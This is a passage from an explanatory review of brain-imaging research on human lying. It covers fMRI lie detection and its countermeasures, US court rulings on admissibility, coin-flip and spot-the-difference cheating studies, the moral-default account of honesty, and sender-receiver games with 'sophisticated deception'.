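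In any experiment where people lie about an item they have memorized and tell the truth about items they haven't, memory alone could produce most of the difference in signal between the lies and the truths, though lying may also contribute.

### Testing the innocent

Most of these experiments compared a person's lies with the same person's truths. A real examiner doesn't know whether the person has lied at all, and needs to know how often the test flags liars (its sensitivity) and how often it clears honest people (its specificity). Andrew Kozel and colleagues were among the few to measure both.

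Kozel's group used mock crimes, usually one in which a participant took either a ring or a watch from a drawer, hid it in a locker, and denied taking anything. Accuracy across three such experiments ranged from 71% to 90%, according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience. For a harder test, the researchers started with 36 people and kept only the 25 whose lies their method had detected in an earlier mock crime. Some of these people then committed a second mock crime and others did not, but all of them denied it. The scan flagged all of the guilty people and 67% of the innocent ones.

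How far a positive result can be trusted depends on how many of the people tested are lying. Suppose that 101 people take the test and one of them is lying. The test flags the liar and 67 of the 100 honest people. Only one of the 68 people flagged is lying, so a positive result is right less than 1.5% of the time. If half of those tested were lying, a positive result would be right about 60% of the time, which is still a poor basis for a conviction. The perfect detection rate also overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers had already removed the 11 people on whom it failed.

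A negative result looks much better on these numbers, because no guilty person passed. Passing would therefore seem to be good evidence of honesty. In the American cases described below, the side that commissioned the scan wanted to show that somebody was telling the truth, so the important question is whether a liar can pass.

### Moving a toe

Early supporters thought brain-imaging lie detectors would be difficult to fool. *Law, Responsibility, and the Brain* (2007) cites accuracies of 80% to 90% in individuals, and proponents' argument that brain imaging is less vulnerable to countermeasures than the polygraph. The argument is reasonable, since people can change their breathing at will but have no obvious way to adjust blood flow in their prefrontal cortex.

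Giorgio Ganis and colleagues tested countermeasures to brain-scan lie detection in 2011. Participants saw a series of dates, one of which they were concealing, and without countermeasures the scan detected the deception in 100% of cases. The researchers then taught them to move the left index finger or a left toe imperceptibly just before pressing the button for certain irrelevant dates. Accuracy fell to 33%. The movements give the irrelevant dates a meaning of their own, so the concealed date stands out less, and participants don't need to control their response to it. This would probably not work against a test that responded to lying itself.

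An examiner might catch movements by recording muscle activity, but this would not reveal purely mental tricks. Chun-Wei Hsu and Ganis later tested two of these. Inverse reports that their 20 participants concealed a secret number while watching lists of numbers on a screen. The tricks made the test 20 percent less accurate, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain imaging lie detector can be beaten with simple techniques*. Accuracy fell most in analyses of a few chosen brain regions. Analyses of the whole brain may resist these tricks better, but they might still fail against one designed to defeat them.

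Memory tests have the same weakness. In 2015 Melina Uncapher and colleagues found that people could hide a real memory of a face, or fake a memory of one, by changing what they tried to recall. This changed activity even in the hippocampus.

### Selling the test, and United States v. Semrau

Two companies began selling brain-scan lie detection in 2006, a year after the accuracy figures of 78% and 88% appeared. No Lie MRI used Langleben's approach, and Cephos used Kozel's. No Lie MRI recommended its services to insurers, to governments that wanted the public to trust their leaders, and to people who were dating.

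The best-known court case is *United States v. Semrau*. Lorne Semrau, on trial for Medicare fraud, said he had not intentionally broken the law. In 2010 his lawyers offered brain scans by Cephos as evidence that he was telling the truth. Cephos had scanned him in three sessions, one of which indicated deception. The company set that result aside, saying he had been tired.

Federal courts apply the *Daubert* standard, under which a judge considers whether a method has been tested and published, whether it has a known error rate and standards for its use, and whether scientists in the field accept it. The magistrate judge in Memphis found that scientists did not generally accept the method, that nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory, and that the decision to discard a session showed how loose the procedures were. Semrau's case also differed a good deal from the experiments, in which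 people with little at stake lied about something that had just happened.

Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, had conducted the scans. He testified that they did not show whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, and that it was "certainly possible" he had lied on some of the important ones. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and in September 2012 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit agreed.

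Two state courts reached the same result under the older *Frye* standard, which depends mainly on whether the relevant scientists accept a method. In *Wilson v. Corestaff Services*, an employment case from 2010, the judge also held that deciding whom to believe is the jury's job. In 2012 a Maryland judge refused to let Gary Smith use a No Lie MRI scan at his second murder trial. The finger-and-toe study featured prominently in that case.

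The magistrate in Memphis wrote that a better-tested version of the method might one day be admissible, even without a measured error rate in real cases. But *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (2024) reports that no such method has proved good enough for testimony. It also mentions the same refusals by American courts, though companies were still advertising such methods. In August 2026, Bratu and colleagues wrote that neither brain measures nor any other approach had yet produced a reliable sign of deception that carries over from one setting to another.

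### Is an imperfect test better than none?

In reply, defenders of the technique point out that courts already accept imperfect evidence, including forensic methods that turned out to be much weaker than juries were told. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that excluding a flawed scientific test doesn't make a verdict more scientific, because jurors then judge witnesses by manner and tone, which is worse. In experiments, people who try to spot liars this way do barely better than chance. Unlike scientists, courts can't put off a decision until a good method exists.

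In *Polygraphy and Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Lie Detection*, which uses data from 2008 and 2009, Langleben, Hakun and Seelig cite laboratory studies with accuracy above 90% and note that this compares favorably with the consensus estimate for the polygraph. They also ran a blind comparison of the two methods on 28 people, each of whom had secretly written down a number from three to eight.

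Schauer is right that courts shouldn't demand perfection, but his argument holds only if the scan is better than a juror's intuition for the person on trial, and the experiments don't establish that. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2013), in *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, conclude that the method is less reliable than courts need. They object in particular that several of the studies depend on reverse inference. A jury might also give a picture of a brain more weight than it deserves. Beating the polygraph in a secret-number task wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would show that scanners are better at finding a number somebody remembers.

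Repeatability is another worry. Meier and colleagues cite an average test-retest reliability of 0.397 for brain activity during tasks, where 1 would mean that differences between people come out the same in a second scan. This figure doesn't translate directly into an error rate for lie detection, which compares answers within one person, but it is low for a test that might send someone to prison.

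A memory test can be useful if people treat it as a test of memory. Police in Japan use the concealed information test, which records responses such as sweating, to find out whether a suspect recognizes details of a crime. But a bystander who saw the stolen watch would recognize it as well as the thief. A test that measures effort could flag an honest witness who finds the truth painful to say, and miss a liar who has rehearsed for months. If the signal comes from whatever stands out, a suspect can weaken it by wiggling a toe. All of these tests can separate lies from truths in an experiment where the lies happen to be harder, more familiar or more conspicuous, but they would be detecting those differences rather than lying itself.

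## Lies people choose to tell for money

Nearly everyone in the card and mock-crime experiments lied because the researchers told them to, so they never had to weigh the money against their conscience or the risk of being caught. A brain region that affects only how inclined people are to lie might not show up in any of those scans.

Greene and Paxton (2009) made this objection to the earlier work in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*. They scanned people's brains while giving them repeated chances to lie for money, and let them choose whether to lie.

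### Will and grace

Greene and Paxton tested two accounts of why people stay honest when cheating would pay. According to the "will" hypothesis, honest people feel the temptation and resist it, while according to the "grace" hypothesis, they aren't tempted. Most of the ordinary people they surveyed favored the will hypothesis.

Some behavioral experiments suggest that honesty takes effort, and others that cheating does. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters but cheating in those who are honest*, review studies in which people cheated more when they were short of sleep or worn out by demanding tasks. In another study, however, people cheated less while they were holding a lot in memory. Time pressure has made people more honest in some experiments and less honest in others, perhaps partly because it matters who gets hurt. Abe (2020), in *Overriding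 a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, cites a meta-analysis in which people's intuitive response was to cheat only when no particular person would suffer.

### Predicting coin flips

Greene and Paxton's 35 participants tried to predict the results of computerized coin flips. A correct prediction won them between $3 and $7, and a wrong one lost them the same amount. On 70 trials they recorded the prediction beforehand by pressing a button, so they couldn't cheat. On another 70 they kept the prediction to themselves, saw how the coin landed, and then reported whether they had been right. A third set of 70 trials also allowed cheating but was worth 50 cents or less per trial, which let cheaters admit some losses and look honest without losing much money. The researchers left this set out of the analysis.

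The chance to cheat was obvious, so the researchers used a cover story. They told participants that the study was about paranormal powers and tested whether people predict the future better when their predictions are private and earn them money. This made the chance to cheat look like an unwanted side effect of the design. If a participant pointed it out during practice, the experimenter agreed that cheating was possible but encouraged them to follow the directions.

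Because the predictions were private, nobody could identify a single lie. Greene and Paxton could only ask whether a person's total was believable. The chance that an honest guesser gets at least k of n flips right is

P(at least k right) = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k flips out of n. In 70 flips an honest guesser should get about 35 right, and totals more than eight or nine away from that are uncommon. Greene and Paxton classified people as dishonest if they reported at least 69% correct, or about 48 flips, which an honest guesser would reach roughly once in a thousand attempts. Fourteen people did, and they averaged 84%. The 14 people with the lowest totals became the honest group. They averaged 52%, close enough to half that the group as a whole showed no significant sign of cheating. The other seven were ambiguous.

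The test of will against grace compares two kinds of trials in which people lost money. In one kind, they admitted a wrong prediction when they could have lied about it. In the other, they had no chance to lie. If honesty takes willpower, honest people should be slower in the first kind and show more activity in regions involved in executive control.

The honest participants took 556 milliseconds to report a loss when they could have cheated and 580 when they couldn't, a difference well within chance. No brain region was more active when they passed up the chance to cheat, even when the researchers lowered the statistical threshold and looked only at regions that had responded in the dishonest group. All 14 said afterward that they had known they could cheat.

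The dishonest group, by contrast, took 800 milliseconds to admit a loss when they could have lied, compared with 611 when they had no choice. These admissions also came with more activity in the anterior cingulate, the DLPFC and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, among other regions. When they reported wins, they were no slower on trials that allowed cheating than on trials that didn't, but the DLPFC was again more active in both hemispheres.

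The executive control regions responded most widely when cheaters truthfully admitted losing, partly because their reported wins mix lies with real wins. Someone who reports 84% correct over 70 flips is claiming about 59 wins, of which about 35 should be real. Averaging the other 24 or so with the real wins dilutes whatever signal the lies produce, while the 11 admitted losses are all decisions not to lie. When Greene and Paxton compared cheaters' wins directly with their admitted losses, they found no difference in the control regions.

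They considered whether cheaters were overriding an honest impulse when they lied, or struggling against temptation throughout and usually failing. The simplest explanation, they suggested, was that the activity came from deciding whether to lie, whatever the decision. That would also explain why the activity was missing in the honest group, who may have decided before the first flip.

The support for grace depends on a null result in 14 people. Such results are usually weak evidence, but this one is stronger because the same comparison gave clear results in a dishonest group of the same size, and a direct test confirmed that the two groups differed in several of the regions. The honest participants might still have felt tempted early on and put the thought aside, which an average over the whole session would miss. Their ventrolateral prefrontal cortex was also more active when they reported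 real wins on trials that allowed cheating, which neither hypothesis predicted. They may have been proud of the win or worried about how it looked.

Greene and Paxton also built a statistical model that used activity in five brain regions to account for 79% of the differences in how often people reported winning. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they selected the model's seven measures from a list of 20, had data from only 35 people, and did not test the model on anyone else.

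Yoneda, Ueda and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic honesty forgoing reward acquisition and punishment avoidance*, repeated the coin-flip design with 33 people in Kyoto. They separated trials on which a correct prediction won money from trials on which it only prevented a loss, because people often go further to avoid losing money than to gain it. On both kinds of trial, the 20 honest participants again showed no slowing and no extra brain activity, even when the search for activity was restricted to the DLPFC. Yoneda and colleagues accept that null findings could reflect a lack of statistical power. The study had only nine dishonest participants, too few to show that the scans could detect the effect in people who cheated.

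Other results suggest that honesty sometimes takes effort. Participants in *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) judged which side of a square held more red dots. When the conflict between money and honesty was ambiguous, honest people took longer to answer than dishonest people. Li and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign of executive control. It might also mean that honest people were counting more carefully, because only they cared about the right answer.

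*Being honest when tempted to cheat elicits activation in reward-related brain regions* raises a different possibility, that people who give up the money get something in return. The study used much the same comparison as Greene and Paxton, between going without a reward by choice and going without one because cheating was impossible. Choosing honesty went with activity in reward-related regions, which Greene and Paxton had not found in their honest group. If honesty is itself rewarding, some people may be tempted by the money but stay honest without needing willpower, because honesty appeals to them more.

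### Reward, and the slippery slope

Whether someone is tempted probably depends on how much they want the money. Abe and Greene (2014) tested this by giving people two tasks in the scanner. In the first, participants could earn money only honestly, and the researchers measured how strongly the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain, responded when participants expected a reward. In the second, participants predicted coin flips, with the usual chances to cheat.

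The response to honest rewards accounted for about 25% of the variance in cheating. People with stronger responses also had more DLPFC activity on both sides of the brain when they had an opportunity to cheat. Abe and Greene suggest that the two hypotheses apply to different people, because those who respond weakly to the prospect of money can be honest by grace, while those who respond strongly need will.

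The nucleus accumbens may well affect the inclination to lie, though a correlation can't show that it causes anyone to cheat. It is very unlikely to be a lie center, because the activity that predicted cheating was measured during a task in which nobody could lie. Signaling games, in which one player sends another a true or false message, also make it hard to separate lying from wanting money, since the person who lies is often the one who wants the money more.

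Emotion might discourage lying if people feel bad when they lie. Engelmann and Fehr (2016), in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, discuss an experiment by Garrett and colleagues that tested whether this feeling wears off. Each participant saw a large, clear picture of a glass jar of pennies and advised a partner, who had a worse picture, about how much money the jar held. The partner was actually working for the researchers.

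In a baseline condition, both players earned more when the partner's estimate was accurate, so honest advice paid best. In other conditions, the participant earned more if the partner guessed too high, and believed the partner didn't know this. The researchers measured dishonesty by comparing each person's advice in these conditions with their baseline advice about the same jar. They tested 55 people, 25 of them in the scanner, with 60 trials in each condition.

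Participants exaggerated by about £7 on average when exaggerating helped them and hurt their partner, and by about £13 when it helped both. They hardly exaggerated when it helped their partner at their own expense. Self-serving exaggeration grew over the 60 trials. In a second experiment, with 25 people, exaggeration grew when only the participant gained but not when only the partner did, so boredom or a general drift toward bigger numbers is unlikely to explain the growth.

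Garrett and colleagues focused their scan analysis on brain areas that a large database of imaging studies links to emotion, mostly in the amygdala. The signal there was weaker late in the task than early on for the same amount of self-serving dishonesty. A larger drop in the signal from one trial to the next also predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the trial after that. When the researchers paired one person's scans with another person's answers, the prediction nearly always disappeared.

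Fading guilt could explain why the lies get bigger, but Engelmann and Fehr think the link to emotion still needs better evidence, such as measurements of bodily arousal during the task and reports of how people felt. Inferring guilt from amygdala activity is a reverse inference. The amygdala's response to dishonesty depended on how much the person had already lied, and there was no response when the researchers averaged over all the trials. One would not expect this pattern from a region that produces lies.

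Dishonesty does not always escalate. Speer and colleagues found no change in cheating over the course of their task, and the first experiment in *Cognitive load promotes honesty* showed a slight trend toward less dishonesty over time. The paper suggests that the payment method may explain the difference. Garrett and colleagues paid people for one randomly chosen trial, while the first experiment in *Cognitive load promotes honesty* paid for every correct trial, so its participants may have grown used to the money and had less reason to lie. Both tasks differ too much from the jar task to count as failed replications, and neither tested the amygdala result.

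### Catching single lies

The coin-flip task has a serious weakness for brain imaging, because researchers can't tell which reported wins are lies. Speer and colleagues designed a task that identifies them. They showed 40 people pairs of cartoon landscapes for six seconds each and told them every pair had three differences. Participants earned 5, 20 or 40 cents for reporting that they had found all three, and didn't have to point them out. Half of the 144 pairs had only one or two differences, so anyone who claimed three on those 72 trials was wrong, and usually lying.

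The researchers told participants that it was a marketing study about how people find products on a shelf. Participants did have to click on the differences in 12 extra trials, which the researchers announced beforehand, and this made the task look less like an invitation to cheat. An honest participant would earn about €7.50, and one who cheated at every opportunity would earn about €35. When the researchers asked what the study was about, no participant mentioned dishonesty.

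On average, participants took 26% of their chances to cheat, but half took 14% or less, and a few cheated almost every time. Participants cheated on 36% of the pairs with two differences and 16% of the pairs with one, which Speer and colleagues take to mean that people prefer smaller lies. Some of the extra false claims about pairs with two differences could be honest mistakes, since it is easier to imagine one difference than two. The researchers had tested the pictures on 205 other people to make such mistakes less likely.

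When people had a chance to cheat, those who cheated less had more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and the TPJ on both sides. Speer and colleagues believe these people were thinking about themselves and whether cheating would fit their self-image. The same regions are active in mentalizing, which Speer and colleagues consider an unlikely explanation because the lies had no identifiable victim, but participants might still have wondered what the experimenter would think. Reward also mattered, as in Abe and Greene's study. The nucleus accumbens was more active in frequent cheaters while they were deciding.

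The main result concerns the left inferior frontal gyrus, which researchers often connect with response inhibition. Speer and colleagues used activity on each trial to predict whether the person would cheat:

log [P(cheat) ÷ P(honest)] = −1.58 + 0.13A + 0.42F + 1.60C − 0.38(F × C)

Here A is activity in the anterior cingulate, F is activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, and C is how much the person cheated overall. The coefficients make sense only if C is measured in standard deviations from the average participant. Because of the last term, the effect of F depends on C. For an average participant, raising F by one unit increases the probability of cheating from about 17% to 24%. For someone two standard deviations above average, the same increase lowers it from about 83% to 78%.

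Speer and colleagues conclude that people have a moral default, the choice they tend to make without effort, and use executive control to go against it. People who are usually honest need control to cheat, while people who usually cheat need it to be honest. The grace hypothesis, that honesty takes no effort, would then describe the first group, and the will hypothesis, that honesty takes self-control, would describe the second.

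This result is hard to reconcile with a lie center in the left inferior frontal gyrus, because activity in a lie center should make a lie more likely in everyone. It also weakens the case for detecting lies from this region, since the same rise in activity is slight evidence of lying in some people and of honesty in others. An examiner would first need to know the person's habits, which have by far the largest coefficient in the equation, 1.60.

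Based on the equation, the reversal also seems to apply to fewer people than the word "cheaters" implies. The effect of F changes direction only when C is about 1.1, which corresponds to cheating on roughly 55% of chances. Below that point, more activity went with more cheating, including for many people who cheated quite often. The theory predicts this if a person's default is whatever they do more than half the time. But the evidence that control helps people to be honest therefore comes from the few heaviest cheaters.

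Speer and colleagues could predict choices on trials left out of the analysis. Given one cheating trial and one honest trial, their model would rank the cheating trial higher 76% of the time. But the model included a separate baseline for each participant, so some of its success may have come from differences in how often participants cheated.

### One region, two patterns

An honest person who cheats and a cheater who tells the truth both engage the inferior frontal gyrus, but Abe pointed out that the study left open whether they engage it in the same way. To find out, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021) reanalyzed the same 40 scans in *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*. For people who seldom cheated, they took the pattern of activity during lies minus honest answers. For people who often cheated, they took honest answers minus lies. They then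 trained a decoder to distinguish the two groups' patterns, using 30 people for training and the other 10 for testing in each of four rounds.

It was right 78% of the time. Average activity in the region was the same in both groups, but its lower part was relatively more active when honest people cheated, and its upper part when cheaters were honest. Activity in the region might reflect whether a choice follows or breaks the norm against cheating. Speer and colleagues also offer a more ordinary explanation, that cheaters have to hold back the wish for money to be honest, while honest people have to hold back the wish to think well of themselves to cheat.

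The way the researchers labelled participants is a weakness. They divided them at the median, which was 10 lies in 72 chances, so someone who lied 12 times counted as a cheater. That person's honest answers were treated as exceptions to a dishonest habit, even though they outnumbered the lies five to one and, under the theory, the person's default should be honesty.

One control analysis is more informative about whether a lie center exists than the main result. The researchers took each participant's lies-minus-honesty pattern and reversed it for a randomly chosen half of the participants. A decoder could not tell the reversed patterns from the originals. If lying had its own pattern in this region, shared across people, the decoder should have done better than guessing. It could still have missed a pattern whose position differed from one brain to the next.

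All of this assumes that activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and anterior cingulate reflects executive control, which is another reverse inference. *Cognitive control promotes either honesty or dishonesty* addressed this problem with EEG and an independent task. Participants first did a Stroop task, the test with words and ink colors mentioned earlier. The researchers identified the brain signal associated with the need for control and found that they could use it to estimate honest and dishonest choices in a separate cheating task. Again, control was associated with cheating in honest people and with honesty in cheaters. Because the Stroop task involves no lying, this is good evidence that the signal reflects control in general.

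Other studies fit the idea of a default, though in less detail. *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty are moderated by individual differences* reports that, in an experiment with 120 people, the effect of stress on cheating depended on a person's moral default. Abe also describes a study of prisoners in which those with stronger psychopathic traits were quicker to decide to cheat and showed less activity in the anterior cingulate when they did. They may have had little honest impulse to override. None of these studies can establish whether control regions are necessary for honesty or for cheating, so researchers have also tested patients with damage to the DLPFC.

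### Lying to the same question nine times

A default is partly habit, but most experiments use each question only once. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions with mouse tracking*, scanned 34 people in Macau who answered 20 trivia questions nine times each, supposedly passing the answers on to another player. The screen marked the correct answer, so participants did not need to know the trivia. It also showed the payment for each answer and, after the first round, how often the participant had already chosen it. The wrong answer paid more in over half of the trials.

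Participants answered by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of the top corners. Someone who is torn between two answers tends to start toward one and bend toward the other. The area between this curve and a straight line gives a measure of conflict for every choice. Xu and colleagues compared it with how inconsistent people were, using a quantity called entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

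where p is the proportion of answers that were lies. Entropy is zero for someone who always lies and for someone who never does. It reaches its maximum of 1 when half of the answers are lies, and is about 0.47 for a person who lies 10% of the time or 90% of the time.

People who were less consistent about whether they lied, as measured by entropy, had more curved mouse paths, a sign of greater conflict (correlation 0.36). How often they lied made no detectable difference after accounting for entropy. By this measure, consistent liars were no more conflicted than consistent truth-tellers. People answered faster in later rounds, but their paths did not get straighter.

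In the scans, activity in the precuneus followed the amount of conflict, and its connection with the anterior cingulate became more prominent over the nine rounds. Patterns of activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, the anterior cingulate and the TPJ reflected how much weight people gave to the money and how often they had made the same choice before. Activity in these three regions was also related to reward and past behavior in the spot-the-difference study.

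The design may have encouraged consistency, because the screen kept reminding people of their earlier choices. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.62. Xu and colleagues calculated that with 34 participants they could reliably detect only correlations of 0.46 or more. They acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect an effect of lying itself.

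## Deceiving another person, with false statements and with true ones

People who cheated on coin flips or on the spot-the-difference task misled the experimenter at most, and had little need to consider whether the experimenter would believe a particular answer. A card task requires even less, since the volunteer only has to remember which card to deny. Someone who lies to a suspicious friend also has to work out what the friend already knows and how the friend will react, which is called mentalizing. A brain region that contributes to deception only through mentalizing could easily go undetected in scans of people denying playing cards.

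### Adding an audience

Lisofsky and colleagues looked for such regions in a 2014 meta-analysis. According to Meier and colleagues, Lisofsky's group wanted to follow up on the inferior parietal activity that Christ and colleagues could not match to any executive task, so they included more experiments in which participants dealt with another person. These experiments barely changed the overall map. Compared with the others, though, they more consistently showed activity during lies in the dorsal (upper) anterior cingulate, the right TPJ and neighboring angular gyrus, and the temporal poles (the front ends of the temporal lobes). Lisofsky and colleagues suggested that the cingulate activity reflected greater conflict, because people feel more obliged to be honest in social situations.

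The difference was especially sharp in the right TPJ. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020) note in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* that lies raised its activity above the level for truths only in the interactive studies. But interactive experiments also tend to let people choose when to lie, and often pay them for lying well, so the audience may not be the only cause.

A better test varies the audience and the lying separately. *Neural correlates of deception in social contexts in normally developing children* did this by having children tell both lies and truths in more and less social conditions. The right precuneus was more active in the more social conditions, with no sign that this depended on whether the child was lying. Lying itself raised activity only in the right inferior parietal lobule, and only at a more lenient statistical threshold.

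### A true message meant to be disbelieved

In Franz Grillparzer's comedy *Woe to Him Who Lies*, a kitchen boy named Leon sets out to free a bishop's nephew from captivity. He tells the guards exactly what he plans to do, and they let him carry on because they don't believe him. Researchers use the term "sophisticated deception" for telling the truth while expecting the listener to take it for a lie. Leon deceives the guards without lying, because he believes what he tells them.

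Prodan and Visu-Petra, in *The Art of Telling the Truth to Deceive*, distinguish it from paltering, in which a speaker misleads with a true statement that the listener is meant to believe. Mary was paltering when she told John about her ex-boyfriend's mononucleosis.

Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015), in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, scanned people who could deceive with either a false statement or a true one. The 34 participants each played 90 rounds of a game as the sender, with a receiver they never met, who was in another building. In each round, the sender saw how much two options, Blue and Red, would pay each player, then told the receiver either "Blue is more profitable for you" or "Red is more profitable for you". The receiver, who couldn't see the payoffs, picked a color, which determined what both players would earn. At the end, the researchers paid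 out one randomly chosen round, worth up to €30.

Suppose that Blue pays the sender €15 and the receiver €5, while Red pays the sender €5 and the receiver €15. The sender wants the receiver to pick Blue. If q is the probability that the receiver follows the message, the sender can expect to earn

from the lie ("Blue"): 15q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 10q

from the truth ("Red"): 5q + 15(1 − q) = 15 − 10q

Lying pays more than telling the truth if q is above one half, and less if it is below. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so a selfish sender must choose the message solely by judging whether the receiver will believe it.

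To identify the sender's intention, the researchers asked after each message which color the sender expected the receiver to choose. They classified the rounds as follows:

| Message | Sender expects the receiver to | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| True | follow it | plain truth |
| True | go against it | sophisticated deception |
| False | follow it | simple deception |
| False | go against it | left out |

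The players' interests conflicted in half of the 90 rounds, as in the example. In 27 rounds the sender earned the same either way, and in 18 the same option was better for both players. Senders sent false messages in 61% of the rounds with a conflict and about 25% of the others. They lied more when they could gain €5 or €10 than when they could gain €1 or nothing, and less when the receiver stood to lose a lot. Sophisticated deception took as long as lying (about 2.6 seconds) and slightly longer than telling the plain truth (about 2.45 seconds), even though a sender who deceives with a true message has no truthful answer to hold back.

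Both kinds of deception involved more activity than plain truths in the right TPJ, the precuneus, the neighboring cuneus (a visual area) and the front of the right frontal lobe. Simple deception also raised activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, where activity increased with the conflict between the players' payoffs. Sophisticated deception instead raised activity in the right superior temporal gyrus. It also produced more activity than simple deception in the TPJ on both sides, which Volz and colleagues interpret as a sign that it requires more mentalizing.

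The researchers conclude that brain activity can reveal an intention to deceive even when the message is true. However, their method of identifying that intention is open to doubt. In rounds where the same option was better for both players, a sender whose true message was disbelieved would lose money. Yet senders expected disbelief after 32% of their true messages in those rounds, and the researchers counted all of those messages as sophisticated deception. Some of these senders may simply have been pessimistic about being believed.

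The senders' own accounts are consistent with this. They estimated that they had deceived the receiver in 44% of the rounds, close to the 43% in which they sent false messages and far below the 66% that the researchers counted as deceptive. They may have thought that only false messages count as deception, or they may not have intended many of the deceptions attributed to them. Nearly two thirds said they hadn't felt that they were lying at all.

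The payoffs are also a confound. Judging by the average rates, about 70% of the false messages came from rounds with a conflict of interest, compared with about a quarter of the plain truths. Senders took longer in rounds with a conflict, whatever they did, so some of the extra activity could come from weighing difficult payoffs. The evidence for the right TPJ was also weak. In the comparison that combined both kinds of deception, the active patch covered only four voxels (108 cubic millimeters). Volz and colleagues did not correct for the number of voxels they examined, which they consider unnecessary with their Bayesian method, but a patch that small could still be noise.

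### What the replication found

Zheltyakova and colleagues repeated the experiment in St. Petersburg with the same 90 rounds and much the same statistics. They scanned 33 people but analyzed only 23, because the other ten had used one of the two kinds of deception too rarely. Participants believed they were playing against a person, though a computer generated the receiver's choices at random.

The right TPJ was again more active for both simple and sophisticated deception than for plain truths, this time over a larger area. So was the precuneus, with its peak slightly to the left of the midline instead of slightly to the right. The replication also found greater activity in two more regions, the left TPJ and the right superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the temporal lobe that is often involved in mentalizing. The researchers used a looser threshold than the original study,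 a probability of about 95% instead of 99.4%. At the stricter threshold, the right TPJ, the precuneus and the right superior temporal sulcus would still show the effect for both kinds of deception, but the left TPJ would show it only for the sophisticated kind.

The replication did not reproduce the activity in the cuneus and at the front of the right frontal lobe. In a direct comparison, sophisticated deception again raised activity more than simple deception in the left TPJ, but not in the right. Volz and colleagues had found extra anterior cingulate activity for simple deception but not for sophisticated deception, which would make sense if the region responds when people hold back the truth. The replication found the reverse. Zheltyakova and colleagues suggest that different analysis software may explain why some results failed to replicate, but with 23 people and small effects, chance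 could also explain it.

Scalp recordings give more direct evidence on whether deception is demanding because liars have to hold back the truth. In *A truth that's told with bad intent*, participants played a face-to-face game in which they lied, told the truth honestly, or told the truth in order to deceive. The medial frontal negativity, a signal of inhibition and conflict, appeared for deceptive truths as well as for lies. Since telling a deceptive truth does not require suppressing the truth, the signal more likely reflects the conflict involved in trying to mislead someone.

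Even if the sender-receiver game overcounts sophisticated deception, Leon's and Mary's tricks are real ways to deceive. Neither of them says anything false or has to suppress a true answer in favor of a false one. Neither falsehood nor suppression of the truth is therefore common to all deception. That leaves the intention to give somebody a false belief, which makes the TPJ the natural place to look.

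### Who gains and who loses

The TPJ is not always more active when people deceive. Shuster and Levy (2020), in *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty*, scanned 28 people playing a similar game, modified so that senders could not easily deceive by telling the truth. The receiver had four options, two of which paid both players nothing. A receiver who ignored the sender's advice and chose another option would have a two-thirds chance of getting no money, so the sender could reasonably assume that the receiver would follow the advice.

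The sender recommended either the option that was better for the receiver or the one that was better for the sender. Shuster and Levy modeled each person's choices as

P(lie) = a + b₁ × (sender's gain from lying) + b₂ × (receiver's loss from the lie)

The weights averaged 0.174 for the sender's gain and −0.169 for the receiver's loss, so the two considerations mattered about equally. Participants who cared more about the money were not reliably more or less concerned about the receiver. Participants lied in 45% of rounds on average, but individual rates ranged from 17% to 90%. Frequent liars were slower to tell the truth and honest people were slower to lie, much as the idea of a moral default would predict.

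The medial prefrontal cortex, the left DLPFC and the insula were more active during lies. The right TPJ was more active during truths, the opposite of what the sender-receiver studies found. However, the printed coordinates put this peak in the lower temporal lobe, too low for the TPJ, perhaps because of a stray minus sign. A separate analysis found a peak that is clearly in the TPJ. As the receiver's potential loss grew, activity there fell in people who gave little weight to the receiver's interests and rose in those who gave them more.

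These results may differ because the games lead senders to think about the receiver in different ways. In the game that Volz and colleagues used, a sender has to predict whether the receiver will believe the message. In Shuster and Levy's version, there is little doubt about that, and the main reason to think about the receiver is concern about the harm the lie would do, which tends to favor honesty.

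Other evidence suggests that harm matters. Zheltyakova and colleagues cite an experiment by Abe and others in which people decided whether to lie in situations described in short stories. The right TPJ was more active for lies than for truths only when the lie would do harm. Harmful and helpful lies also seem to involve different regions when people judge them instead of telling them. *Dissociable neural systems for moral judgment of anti- and pro-social lying* reports no overlap in activity between the two, although a weaker shared response could have fallen below the threshold.

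White lies are harder to sort by motive, because many benefit both the liar and someone else. Kim and Kim (2021), in *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, tried to find out which benefit people had in mind. Their 36 participants reported which side of a screen had more dots, and could earn points only by giving the wrong answer. They were told that each point would take ten seconds off a session of unpleasant noise for themselves, for the next person in the study, or for both, though the session never took place. Participants lied more readily for themselves, or for both, than for the other person alone.

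Kim and Kim trained a decoder on activity in the medial prefrontal cortex to distinguish chances to lie for oneself from chances to lie for the other person. They then applied it to scans from the rounds in which a lie would benefit both. They treated a person's white lies as more selfish the further that person's pattern fell on the "self" side of the decoder's boundary. People with higher selfishness scores had more activity in the ventral (lower) and rostral (front) parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, and their pattern in the ventral part looked more like the one for selfish lies.

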